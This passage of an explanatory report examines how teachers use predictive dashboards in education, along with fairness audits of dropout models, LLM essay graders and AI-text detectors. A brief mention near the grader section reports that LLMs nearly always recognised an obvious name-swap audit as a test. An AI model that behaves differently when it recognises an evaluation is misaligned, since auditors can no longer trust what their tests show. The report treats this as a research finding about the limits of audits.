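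The reported results don't directly rank explanation against the other things teachers want, but they show what teachers bring up. In a Stanford project that Ler describes, teachers worried mainly about inaccuracies, generic output and cheating, and weighed a tool's flexibility against the time it took to use well. More than 80% of teachers in a Brazilian survey said they had only basic or limited knowledge of AI, and they named lack of training and technical support as the main obstacles. Viberg and colleagues cite a survey of 792 teachers in the United Arab Emirates in which actual use of an adaptive learning platform was associated with trust, workload, ease of use, support from colleagues and a feeling of ownership. Fit with teaching aims also matters, since 54% of teachers in the NPR/Ipsos poll thought AI makes it harder for students to learn to think critically.

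Explanation is missing from all of these lists. This may be partly because many teachers now think of chatbots when asked about AI. Ler cites an analysis of more than 13,000 conversations in which teachers mostly asked an AI for help with tasks such as planning lessons and writing assessments. A teacher can judge a lesson plan by reading it but can't judge a risk score that way, so she might care much more about reasons if a researcher asked her specifically about early warning systems.

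In a 2026 survey of 2,069 American public school teachers by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, only 18% had formal written guidance on using AI at work, and 58% had none on using it for grading and feedback. Of those with formal guidance, 69% said that it encouraged them to use AI, compared with 51% of those with informal guidance. Ler concludes that written policy increases use, but these figures show only that teachers felt encouraged. Schools that are enthusiastic about AI may also be more likely both to write a policy and to make it encouraging.

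Teachers' ratings of their own knowledge are also unreliable. Ler describes research presented at the 2026 LAK conference that compared teachers' ratings of their AI literacy with their test scores and found a low correlation. Some teachers overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves. Confidence, which the six-country survey linked to trust, is therefore weak evidence that a teacher can tell when the software is wrong.

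### How university instructors read dashboards

Research on teachers' trust in generative AI has concentrated on schools, according to *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* (2025). Two studies from the Singapore University of Social Sciences concern university instructors and ordinary dashboards. For *Exploring Instructors' Interpretation Patterns with Feedback Dashboards*, Lin and Chailis (2026) interviewed 13 instructors about how they made sense of the data on a dashboard. The instructors relied heavily on what they knew about their own courses. They frequently explained the results to themselves, compared them with their beliefs and drew on past teaching.

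Instructors therefore judge a dashboard's explanation against the one they already have. An instructor who attributes a drop in activity in week six to a public holiday may be right, but she might also blame a holiday whenever the figures are disappointing. The interviews show how instructors interpret data but not how often they do so correctly.

In the companion study, *Profiling Instructors' Acceptance of Feedback Dashboards*, Chailis and Lin (2026) sorted instructors by their answers to questions based on Davis's technology acceptance model. They found four groups: enthusiastic, moderate, cautious and resistant adopters. Each successive group found the dashboards less useful and less easy to use, liked them less and had less intention of using them. Since the groups fall in the same order on every measure, they seem to differ more in how far they accept the dashboards than in their reasons.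 A university would still have to ask its resistant instructors what they object to.

Teachers who agree to try a dashboard tend to like it. In *Evaluation of the piloting*, Jović (2026) reports that teachers in a European pilot rated their dashboards positively for clarity and usability and often used them to identify students at risk. One of the project's partners produced the evaluation.

Some researchers would rather let users build the measures themselves. *Human-Centred Development of Indicators for Self-Service Learning Analytics* (2026) presents the Indicator Editor, which lets users control how the software turns data into an indicator, such as a weekly count of logins. Someone who has built an indicator knows what went into it and needs no separate explanation. A study with 15 users found signs that this control improved transparency, trust, satisfaction and acceptance, but it had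 no comparison group. Lee, Jain and colleagues similarly found that being able to change the result of fair-division software helped more reliably than an explanation of it. However, nobody can build a neural network's prediction by hand in this way, and building indicators takes time, which the surveys suggest teachers lack.

### What tutors did with OU Analyse

The Open University's records are rare in covering use over whole courses. In 2015–16 the university offered OU Analyse to 59 volunteer tutors on nine first-year courses. Seven never opened it, and half opened it in at most about 13% of the weeks, or roughly five weeks of a forty-week course. Only 5–6% of the tutors attended the online briefings about it. This suggests that teachers who ask for training in surveys may not attend it, although these tutors worked part-time on contracts that gave them little reason to do so.

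The dashboard marked a student as at risk if at least three of four models predicted that she would not submit her next assignment. Two of the models compared her with similar students from the previous year, one by background and the other by online activity. A panel showed how closely she resembled those students, which partly explained the prediction.

In interviews, six tutors described the dashboard as easy to use. They looked mainly at the colours and at students' online activity, usually just before an assignment was due, and did not use the panel of similar students. Most flags confirmed what the tutors already suspected, but a few identified students they had not worried about. One tutor said that maths students can work offline, so she would check before believing that an inactive student was in trouble. She could question the flag without an explanation of how the models had weighed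 the data, because she knew what data the system used.

Over four years, 1,159 teachers on 231 courses opened OU Analyse at least once. In its account of the traffic-light trial, the Open University warns against assuming that tutors who use the dashboard also use its predictions. A login record cannot show whether a tutor opened the dashboard for the predictions or for the assignment scores and activity data beside them.

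Herodotou and colleagues studied more than 14,000 students and 559 teachers on 15 courses. Of the teachers, 189 had access to OU Analyse. Students did best when their teachers opened it in 10% to 40% of the weeks and contacted those it flagged, performing significantly better than the same teachers' students had the year before, when the teachers had no predictions.

Comparing teachers with themselves removes lasting differences between good and bad teachers, but not the effect of changes in a teacher. For example, a teacher who became more determined to chase up absent students would open the dashboard, and her students would benefit even without it. Because the teachers chose how often to look, a university cannot assume that requiring use in the 10–40% range would produce the same results. The analysis also does not show what a prediction adds to a simple list of students who have stopped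 logging in. In *Are We Living in LA (P)LA Land?*, a study of 30 of the university's tutors, Olney, Walker and colleagues (2021) say that researchers have published a lot about building dashboards and models but little about their effect on practice.

### Course Signals and the retention claim

Purdue University piloted its Course Signals system in 2007. An algorithm combined a student's grades, academic history, background and activity on the course website into a red, yellow or green light, and instructors sent messages urging struggling students to change their habits or get help. Purdue staff reported in EDUCAUSE Review that 162 instructors had used the system in more than 100 courses by 2012.

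The staff thought instructors did not use the system enough. Instructors intervened 2.3 times on average overall, compared with 4.8 to 6.2 times in successful courses, depending on the semester. The staff pointed to heavy workloads. They also found it difficult to explain to students how the system calculated the light, so they made a short video. They did not report testing whether the video affected anyone's response.

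Their most influential claim was that students who took Signals courses were more likely to stay at Purdue. After four years, 69% of students who had taken no Signals course were still there, compared with 87% of those who had taken one and 93% of those who had taken two or more. Colleges took notice because students who stay keep paying fees, so a system with an effect of that size would pay for itself.

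In *What the Course Signals "Kerfuffle" is About* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2013), Mike Caulfield, a writer on educational technology, explained the flaw. Students who leave early take fewer courses of every kind, including Signals courses. Suppose 1,000 students plan to take one course in each of two terms, and a coin toss decides whether each course uses Signals. After the first term, 200 students leave for reasons unrelated to the software.

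| Signals courses taken | Students | Stayed for the second term | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 200 | 67% |
| One | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Two | 200 | 200 | 100% |

In this example, retention rises steeply with the number of Signals courses students take, even though the software had no effect. This happens because only students who stay can take a second one.

Another pattern in Purdue's data fits this account. In the early years, students who took a single Signals course were much more likely to stay. Times Higher Education's *Student retention software comes under microscope* reports that this advantage vanished once the programme had spread and more students took at least one Signals course. If the software had been keeping students at Purdue, a single course should have continued to help. Alfred Essa, an analyst at the publisher McGraw-Hill, then reproduced Purdue's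 pattern in a simulation where students received chocolates instead of taking Signals courses. The blog e-Literate published his analysis.

Purdue never answered the criticism properly, and about two years later a university spokesman was still promoting the retention figures. e-Literate's *Instructure DIG and Student Early Warning Systems* notes, as accounts of the dispute often do not, that the critics showed the retention claim to be unsupported rather than false, and that they did not challenge the finding that grades improved within Signals courses. In statistics, for example, the share of D and F grades fell from 31% to 14%. But Purdue compared the class with an earlier one, so other changes to the course or the exam could have contributed.

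The episode is still a standard warning that an impressive correlation does not establish a cause. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) uses it this way, even though it argues for much more ambitious predictive systems. Selection can also make useful work look harmful. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) examines college advisers who had a risk algorithm and finds that some of their actions were associated with worse outcomes for students, probably because the advisers were reaching students in trouble whom the algorithm had missed, such as those who had not turned up for an appointment.

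e-Literate also describes what later companies copied from Purdue. They took over the predictive model but mostly left out the carefully tested emails that sent students to the tutoring centre. Instead, they gave the risk information to instructors and let them decide what to do, which made the whole system depend on whether instructors used it.

### The 73-school trial and later alerts

Random assignment avoids Purdue's problem. *Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial that randomly assigned 73 high schools in the American Midwest, covering 37,671 students in their first two years of high school. In 2014–15, 37 of the schools adopted the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS), a seven-step process for identifying and supporting students at risk, while the other 36 carried on as usual.

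| Outcome after one year | EWIMS schools | Other schools | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of teaching time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% | No |

The EWIMS indicators are as easy to read as Chicago's on-track rule, yet staff in nearly all the schools put little of the seven-step process into practice. This suggests that opacity was not the main obstacle to use. EWIMS schools were more likely than the other schools to report having an early warning system and a team to run it, but they did not review data more often or offer more kinds of support.

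This makes the improvements in attendance and course failure hard to explain. Staff may have given the same amount of help but directed it to students who needed it more. Teachers who knew that the school was counting failures may also have become more willing to pass borderline students, which would be consistent with the lack of change in the share of students short of credits. Faria and colleagues leave the cause of the improvements to future research. They also caution that better attendance and fewer failures may not lead to more graduations, because the evidence linking them is correlational.

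Later results have been mixed. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) cites an early synthesis that found mixed effects and newer work in which coaching guided by predictions helped community college students stay enrolled. Automated messages have done less well. *Keeping an Eye on Students* evaluates a German university's emails to students with a high calculated risk of dropping out and finds no significant effect on average. Students who had been active before the warning registered for exams in up to two fewer courses and got slightly better grades, while inactive students did not respond.

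British universities tried directing students with poor attendance to wellbeing services, and Times Higher Education's *Student well-being 'nudges' have 'no measurable impact'* reports that this did not change their engagement in any of the trials. At Northumbria University, the students the system flagged as having low wellbeing overlapped little with those who had reported it themselves at enrolment. Explaining the flags clearly would not have helped, because the system was flagging the wrong students.

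### Teaching assistants and AI feedback

In a 2026 trial at the University of Michigan, Lu, Ju and colleagues tested a program called FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants (*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*). They recorded what staff did with each suggestion rather than just counting logins.

For each item on the marking rubric, the program highlights the relevant sentences in a student's essay, judges whether the essay meets the requirement and drafts a comment. The marker can move the highlighting, reverse the judgement and keep, edit or discard the comment. The feedback box starts out empty, so the AI's comments reach the student only if the marker chooses to include them, though she can still choose carelessly.

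Half the students received AI-assisted feedback on their first essay and ordinary feedback on their second, and the other half had the reverse. Students' revisions were half a standard deviation better after AI-assisted feedback, which would move an average student up to about the 70th percentile. The two groups did equally well on a test after the revision. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* suggests that the program improves learning, but the trial found a benefit only in the revised essays.

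The assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's rubric judgements and corrected the other 12%, according to the same article. This is direct evidence of reliance, though the 88% includes any wrong judgements that the assistants failed to notice. Students' revisions improved more when assistants adopted more of the AI's constructive comments, but the assistants may have adopted more where the comments were good.

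The highlighting is a kind of explanation, because it shows an assistant where to check the AI's judgement. It also addresses a complaint about workload. Five experienced assistants whom Lu and colleagues followed through a semester described searching essays for the relevant sentences as especially time-consuming. The trial couldn't test whether the highlighting made assistants more willing to use the AI's judgements, because everyone who received the judgements also saw the highlighting.

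The assistants used the program as part of their job, after training and a competitive selection. The trial shows how people work with a tool that their course has adopted, but not whether instructors would choose it or keep using it after the researchers left.

### Use with and without explanations

None of these deployments compared staff who saw explanations with staff who saw the same outputs without them. The Midwestern schools without EWIMS had no new system, and the Michigan assistants worked either with the whole program or without it. The Open University study compared teachers' results before and after they had the dashboard. No published trial of a working educational system seems to have tested explanations separately. *Explainability in Predictive Learning Dashboards*, a review, concludes that technically sound explanations are often hard to use in teaching, but this finding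 concerns design, not how often instructors open a dashboard.

Institutions buy and use systems that give no explanations. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes a college whose advisers work from a company's list of at-risk students. The college cannot see why the model gave a student her score, change the model or ask the company. Its advisers have a limited number of appointments and use the list when deciding who gets them. Adoption in such a case may depend more on the college's contract and the advisers' workload than on trust, and it does not show whether the advisers would use the list better if it came with reasons.

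A university with a working dashboard could run the missing test with little extra work. All tutors would see the predictions, but a random half would also see the reasons for them. The university would record for a full course how often each tutor opened the predictions and which students they contacted. It should randomize tutors instead of students, because a tutor who reads the reasons for some students will learn which signs the system uses and apply them to the others. It should also compare the contacts with what later happened to students whom neither group contacted. Otherwise a rise in use could mean only that tutors were following up more false alarms because of the explanations.

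## Audits of fairness in predicting and grading learners

If explanations led tutors to follow up more false alarms, some groups of students might get more of the extra calls. Software can be right about most students and still make far more mistakes about one group than another, and a tutor who looks at one flag at a time cannot notice this. Researchers audit the software to find such differences. They compare its predictions or marks for many students with what happened later or with human marks, and count the mistakes separately for each group.

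### Where unfairness can enter

A predictive model learns from past results, so someone has to decide which results count as failure. The Ontario college in *Fairness Theatre* counts students as successful only if they finish their programme within the permitted time. Students who transfer elsewhere or run out of money get the same label as those who fail their exams. Poorer students run out of money more often, so a model trained on these labels will reflect family income as well as academic difficulty. The college had also run support programmes for years but gave the researchers no record of who took part, so some students in the data may have succeeded only because of that help.

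Even when a program does not use race or income as inputs, a student's postal code, first language or way of paying fees can act as a proxy, an input that carries some of the same information.

Small groups cause a different problem, because a program has few cases to learn from. Of the Ontario college's 168,550 student records, 154 belong to an "unknown gender" category that mixes non-binary students with people who did not answer. The researchers' test data included 42 of these students. Of the 18 who succeeded, the model wrongly predicted that 6 would fail. It made the same mistake for about 3% of successful women and 7% of successful men. With only 18 students, a single case changes the rate by almost six points, so the researchers cannot tell from this audit how badly the model serves this group. Small school districts sometimes start from a model trained on data from larger districts,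 and Gillani and colleagues warn that this can spread bias.

Most models produce a probability, and the school or developer picks the threshold above which a student counts as at risk. Lowering the threshold identifies more struggling students but also flags more who would have passed, and the extra flags may go mostly to students in one group.

Even a good prediction can do harm, depending on how a school uses it. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* warns that advisers may offer less to a student labelled as at risk and so cause the predicted failure. It recommends that the software point to available support instead of labelling the student.

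### Four measures

Kieser and colleagues give these test results for the imaginary early warning system that flagged Dana.

| | Failed the exam | Passed the exam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 900 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is again 37.5%, because 30 of the 80 flagged students failed. The false-alarm rate is about 5%, because 50 of the 950 students who passed were flagged. Precision matters most to Dana's teacher, who must decide how seriously to take a flag. The false-alarm rate matters to a student who is on course to pass and doesn't want the school to treat her as likely to fail.

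Sensitivity is the share of failing students the system flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. A head of school who wants to reach every student in trouble should look at this figure first.

A model that flags students by their predicted risk of failing is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the students it gives a 30% risk do fail. It is calibrated across groups if this holds in each group separately. Without calibration across groups, a teacher would need to know a student's group to interpret a 30% risk.

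### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a school has two groups of 1,000 students. In group A 20% fail, and in group B 5% fail. The software has a sensitivity of 60% and a precision of 50% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who fail | 200 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 120 | 30 |
| Missed | 80 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 30 |
| Correctly cleared | 680 | 920 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
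| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 120 of 800 = 15% | 30 of 950 ≈ 3% |

Flagged students are equally likely to fail in both groups, and the software flags the same share of failing students in each. Yet among students who would pass, those in group A are nearly five times as likely to be flagged.

The cause is arithmetic. If p is a group's failure rate, then

false-alarm rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p)

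The last factor is 0.25 for group A and about 0.05 for group B. So when failure rates differ between groups but sensitivity and precision are equal, the false-alarm rates must differ, unless the software never raises a false alarm. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for calibrated scores.

Equalising the false-alarm rates would make the groups differ in precision or sensitivity instead. To bring group B up to 15% at the same sensitivity, the school would have to flag about 143 of its passing students, and precision for group B would fall to 17%. Raising the threshold for group A would cut its false alarms, but the software would miss more of the group's failing students. Some people instead want software to flag the same share of every group, which researchers call statistical parity. Here the shares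 are 24% and 6%, and making them equal would mean ignoring that four times as many students in group A fail.

The school therefore has to choose which measure of fairness matters most, and that should depend on what a flag does. If a flag brings an offer of tutoring, unequal sensitivity is worse, because more of the failing students in one group go without help. If it keeps a student out of an advanced course, unequal false-alarm rates are worse. A company's claim that its product is fair is of little use to the school unless the company names the measure it used.

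### Audits of predictions

In *Inside the Black Box* (2023), Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues used a national survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002 and later attended a four-year college. Their models predicted who would earn a bachelor's degree and were correct about 77% of the time. The table gives the results for one common type of model.

| Group | Earned a degree | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates correctly predicted to fail |
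|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72% | 12% | 35% |
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 27% |
| Black | 56% | 19% | 67% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 72% |

The paper concludes that the models are biased against Black and Hispanic students. This is clearly right for admissions, because a college that relied on the models would turn away more Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated. For tutoring, the last column matters more. The models missed about two-thirds of the White students and three-quarters of the Asian students who did not graduate, so a support office that used them would overlook these students most often. Combining the columns also shows that flags were more reliable for Black students, with a precision of roughly 74%, compared with a little over half for White students.

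Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) found in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* that hiding group membership from dropout models did little to make them fairer. They used records from a large American public university to predict which of 93,457 campus students and 24,198 online students would no longer be enrolled a year after starting. One version of each model used gender, minority status, financial need and whether the student was the first in the family to attend college, and the other left out all four. Accuracy for campus students was 83.9% either way, and for online students it was 75.8% with the four attributes and 75.6% without. The gaps in errors between groups hardly changed, and the campus models remained unfair on every attribute.

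The other inputs were weak proxies for the four attributes. When the researchers tried to predict the attributes from them, they had some success only with gender. Group membership alone also explained almost nothing about who dropped out. Leaving out the attributes might matter more at a university with wider gaps in dropout rates.

Yu and colleagues nevertheless recommend including the attributes, because doing so slightly lowered disadvantaged students in the risk ranking. Online students with high financial need fell by an average of 60 places among 6,939. Whether this is fairer depends again on what the flag leads to. These students escape some stigma but become less likely to get a call, even though they dropped out more often than other online students (45.8% compared with 40.5%).

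Other audits have found more equal performance. Glandorf, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction*, studied 33,133 students at the University of California, Irvine. Their model separated dropouts from other students about equally well in every group, and slightly better among low-income and minority students. They measured this by the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen dropout a higher risk than a randomly chosen student who stays. This measure compares students within a group, so it does not show how many false alarms each group would get if the university applied one threshold to everybody. Among minority students 18.9% dropped out, compared with about 13% overall, a large enough difference for the conflict between measures to arise.

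An audit at one institution is also weak evidence about another. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tested neural networks that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. On Eedi, a school maths platform, the networks scored about two points lower for pupils eligible for free school meals, using the Irvine measure on a 100-point scale, while gender made almost no difference. On data from the Open University, the same kinds of network did worse for women, and neither disability nor living in a poor area had a measurable effect.

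### Attempts to repair the predictions

Gándara and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the gaps. Giving more weight to successful students from disadvantaged groups barely helped, which suggests that their small numbers in the data were not the main cause. Building a fairness requirement into the training worked best and lowered accuracy by only one or two points, but no technique closed the gaps completely.

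A college that buys its software cannot retrain it and can only adjust the scores it receives. *Fairness Theatre* tests six such adjustments on a model the researchers built to resemble the Ontario college's system. The model predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic students. It missed 56% of the international students who went on to struggle, compared with 44% of the domestic ones.

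Two of the adjustments widened this gap. The researchers had set both to treat the smallest group, here international students, as the disadvantaged one. One adjustment raised the share of struggling international students whom the model missed from 56% to 77%. The other narrowed the gap when the researchers had it identify the disadvantaged group from the actual predictions instead.

Another method narrowed the gap between men and women by missing more struggling students of both sexes. The share of struggling women the model missed rose from 56% to 84%, and the share of struggling men from 41% to 73%. The gap shrank from about 15 points to 10, so a dashboard that showed only the gap would suggest an improvement. One more method gave all groups similar flag rates by flagging about half the students. The model's original flag rates, 8% to 25%, were close to what the advisers could handle.

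The researchers could not compare their model with the college's real system, so the exact figures may not apply there. Whatever the figures, a school that tracks only the gap between groups can make things worse for every group and count it as an improvement.

### Audits of essay graders

Unlike a dropout prediction, an essay mark cannot be checked against a later outcome. Auditors therefore compare the software's marks with human marks, or alter an irrelevant detail about the student and see whether the mark changes.

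*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested an LLM grader on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Human raters had sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands. Speakers of some languages write better English on average, so Gayed compared essays only within the same band. In every band, the LLM gave speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish higher marks than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Among essays that human raters had placed in the low band, the LLM rated 51% of the European group's essays medium, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

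The bands are broad, so the European writers may have been nearer the top of each one, in which case the LLM was partly right. It may instead have reacted to sentence patterns unrelated to quality. The public data give only the band for each essay, so Gayed cannot tell which explanation is correct. He could rule out the small set of 480 marked essays used to train the grader as a cause, because Korean and Spanish speakers had written nearly the same number of them, but the LLM marked Korean speakers down and Spanish speakers up.

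Automated graders err in different directions. The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, describes research in which ChatGPT marked Asian American students' essays lower than human raters did. An older program, e-rater, had inflated the marks of TOEFL candidates from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. The amount of training data also matters. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined automatic scoring of 21 science questions and found no bias against English learners when the training data included about 1,000 or more of their answers per question, but could not rule out bias with only about 200.

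Other researchers keep the essay the same and change the description of the writer. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, reports that the now outdated ChatGPT 3.5 changed its scores when the student's stated race, class or school changed. A Stanford team led by Mei Tan tested written feedback in a similar way. The researchers told Fox News that the AI relied on praise for students identified by race or disability and gave them less criticism they could use. They said its feedback to students described as English learners was often "intensely negative and corrective". Both patterns deprive students of help with revising, and comparing marks would not reveal either one.

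Fairness tests that change only a person's name are hard to interpret. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five LLMs 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the applicant's name varied. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable effect. The LLMs nearly always recognised an obvious audit as one, and which candidate came first in a list mattered as much as any demographic difference. An LLM grader may therefore pass a name-swap test because it recognised the test, or fail because of the layout of the question.

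Real essays seldom state the writer's race, but their style can still affect the grade. In the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, casual English lowered an essay's score by up to 1.9 points out of 10 even though the content was the same. If one group of students writes more casually than another, the grader will mark that group down without any information about who they are. There is weaker evidence that LLMs can infer the group itself. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, found that LLMs were poor at predicting a writer's race from an essay.

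Audits of graders also go out of date. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that a version upgrade shifted one model family's scores by up to 13% of the scale. Two LLMs that matched human markers' ranking of essays equally well differed by as much as 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. With a fixed pass mark, a student's result could depend on which grader the school uses. The paper recommends adjusting a grader against 30 to 100 human-marked essays and rechecking it regularly.

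### Detectors of AI-written text

When a detector of AI-written text raises a false alarm, the school may accuse an innocent student of cheating. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese education forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors cleared nearly all the American essays but labelled an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. Many detectors measure how predictable the words in a text are, and people writing in a second language tend to use common, predictable words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share labelled as AI-written fell to about 12%.

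Later work shows that the bias is avoidable. In 2024 researchers at ETS, which runs the TOEFL, trained detectors on essays from the GRE, another of its exams, and reported near-perfect accuracy with no bias against non-native speakers. These detectors were trained on the kind of essay they were used to assess, while general-purpose detectors may not have been.

Neither result gives the error rate of a detector sold in December 2026, when students use much newer chatbots. A school can measure false alarms itself by running the detector on essays written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Hardly any of those essays contain AI text, so nearly every flag is an error. The school can then compare false-alarm rates by students' first language.

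### Bias in human grading

Human markers are the usual alternative to software, and most of these audits use their marks as the standard. In 2012 Rema Hanna and Leigh Linden published an experiment in which teachers in India marked exam scripts randomly labelled with a caste, age and gender. Scripts labelled as lower caste received marks 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. In 2020 David Quinn reported an experiment in which more than 1,500 American teachers rated a second-grader's story about his brother, named either Dashawn or Connor. Teachers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to judge the writing at or above grade level when the name was Dashawn, which suggested a Black family. The difference disappeared when teachers used a rubric with specific criteria.

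Some teachers also hold back criticism from students of certain backgrounds, sometimes for fear of seeming unfair, according to The Hechinger Report. Tan thinks AI models have picked up this habit from human writing.

These effects are small beside the 1.9 points that an LLM could deduct for casual English, but the experiments differ too much to rank their results. A fair comparison would require people and software to mark the same scripts under the same randomly chosen names. *Teacher Biases and AI*, the trial with 3,000 teachers, does not make this comparison, because teachers give every mark, with or without an AI's help. Until someone does, agreement between an automated grader and human markers shows that the software resembles people, including in any biases they have.

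Schools can at least remove students' names and background details before marking. That would have hidden the labels on the Indian scripts, but not the brother's name inside the American story. A student's style and dialect would also remain visible to both human markers and software.

### Whether explanations expose unfairness

A teacher may wrongly conclude that race played no part in a flag because it is not among the listed reasons. The Ontario model's 46 inputs include part of the postal code and the student's first language, either of which could carry information about ethnic background. An explanation that lists the postal code does not show whether it matters because of a long bus journey or because of who lives there. A dishonest developer could also build software whose SHAP results hide a bias.

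A list of predictors that includes race can also mislead, by making a model seem to depend on race more than it does. Ethnicity was among the ten most important predictors at Irvine after the first year, but scrambling the ethnicity data reduced the model's performance by only about 1%, compared with 23% for college grades. Parents would understandably be alarmed to see ethnicity among the reasons for a flag, although removing such attributes at Yu's university changed almost nothing.

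Explaining one case cannot show a difference between groups. Suppose the software flags one student from group A and one from group B, both for three missing problem sets, and both would have passed. Their explanations are identical and could both be faithful to the model, even if the software wrongly flags 120 students in one group and 30 in the other. Someone can discover that unfairness only by counting the wrong flags in each group. The Stanford feedback study is a real example. According to The Hechinger Report, the differences it found would be hard to notice in any single piece of feedback but were clear across hundreds of essays.

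Advisers also see explanations only for students a model flags. *Fairness Theatre* illustrates this with an invented international student who is struggling in his third language. The model predicts that he will succeed, because international students usually have, so his adviser receives neither a flag nor an explanation.

Explanations can still suggest where to look for proxies. A school could collect the explanations for all flagged students and sort them by group. If postal code appeared often for one group, the school could change it in copies of those students' records, run the software again and count how many flags cleared. If many did, that would be good evidence that postal code was acting as a proxy for group membership, but the school could run this test only if the company let it use altered records.

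Counting errors requires much less access. Any college that has the scores, the later results and the students' groups can fill in a table like the one for groups A and B without seeing inside the model. The usual obstacle is missing data about students. The Ontario college knew whether a student was the first in their family to attend for only 47% of students, so the researchers could not audit errors for first-generation students. Helping flagged students also distorts the count, because a correct flag followed by effective tutoring looks like a false alarm.

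A readable model would let an auditor see whether the postal code is in the formula and how much it counts, and these studies suggest that such a model is only slightly less accurate than a complex one. Yu and colleagues tested both kinds on the same campus students and found accuracy of 83.6% for a simple statistical model and 83.9% for a complex one. At Irvine, the best complex model was also only slightly more accurate than the simple one. The auditor would still have to count the errors, because a formula with no suspicious inputs can produce the false-alarm rates of groups A and B.

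### Whether accurate prediction can be unjust

In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021) argue that equal error rates would not make these systems just. Black children in the United States are more than twice as likely as White children to attend high-poverty schools, which harms their results. A model trained on those results can accurately predict that more Black students will fail. If a school uses that prediction to decide who gets an opportunity, it carries the disadvantage from one stage of schooling into the next, and a perfectly accurate model would do this most efficiently.

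Madaio and colleagues make a similar point about software that monitors students during online exams. Even if it recognised every face equally well, it would still flag unusual movement as suspicious, which disadvantages disabled students and those looking after a child at home. Improving its accuracy would not help, because the software relies on a flawed idea of normal behaviour. They therefore want the people affected to take part in research on such systems from the start, with the power to stop a project.

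They attribute the view they oppose to a review by Kizilcec and Hansol Lee. On that view, educational innovations are generally beneficial, and the task is to spread their benefits fairly. Gándara and colleagues give a more specific reply by distinguishing statistical unfairness from unfair use. They point out that a model that predicts worse results for minority students could direct more financial aid to them. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* calls narrower gaps between groups the strongest documented benefit of advising guided by predictions. Abandoning the software would also leave people with biases of their own to choose whom to help.

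The reply holds only where a flag leads to help that works. In that case, flagging more students from a group that schools have served badly is a way to make up for that treatment. Where a flag lowers expectations or closes off a course, Madaio and colleagues are right that greater accuracy makes matters worse. The evidence on help is mixed. The intervention in the 73-school trial reduced course failures, but the German university's warning emails had no significant average effect. Settling the question for a particular system requires records of what staff did after each flag and whether it helped. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that Wisconsin's dropout warning system ran for about a decade without systematic records of this kind.

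## Wisconsin's dropout warning system

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012 to predict which students would drop out, according to *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, which summarises a 2023 investigation by The Markup, a technology news outlet. The year before, the department had asked for $20 million in dropout-prevention grants for struggling districts. Governor Scott Walker instead cut nearly $800 million from school funding over two years, including the grants. Officials hoped DEWS would narrow some of the country's widest racial gaps in graduation rates. In 2022, 94% of White students in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with 82% of Hispanic and 71% of Black students.

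Knowles, the analyst who built DEWS, reports in *Of Needles and Haystacks* that the system eventually gave nearly 225,000 students in grades six to nine a prediction at the start and end of each school year.

### How the score worked

DEWS used more than 40 inputs. Some described the student: test scores, attendance, suspensions, changes of school, race, gender, disability, and whether the family's income was low enough for free or reduced-price lunch. Others described the student's year group, including its average test scores and the share of its students who were not White.

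Each year the department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent cohorts whose graduation results it knew. For 2020–21, it therefore trained the eighth-grade model on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The models combined the results of many decision trees, so counsellors could not work out a score on paper, as they can with Chicago's on-track rule.

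Each student got a score from 0 to 100 for their chance of graduating on time, with a margin of error of about 3 points for nearly everyone. Students got a red "high risk" label if their score plus the margin was below 78.5, which usually meant a score below about 75.5. They got a green "low risk" label if their score minus the margin was above 78.5, and a yellow "moderate risk" label otherwise. The department chose 78.5 to get a suitable number of students in each category, and schools could set their own threshold.

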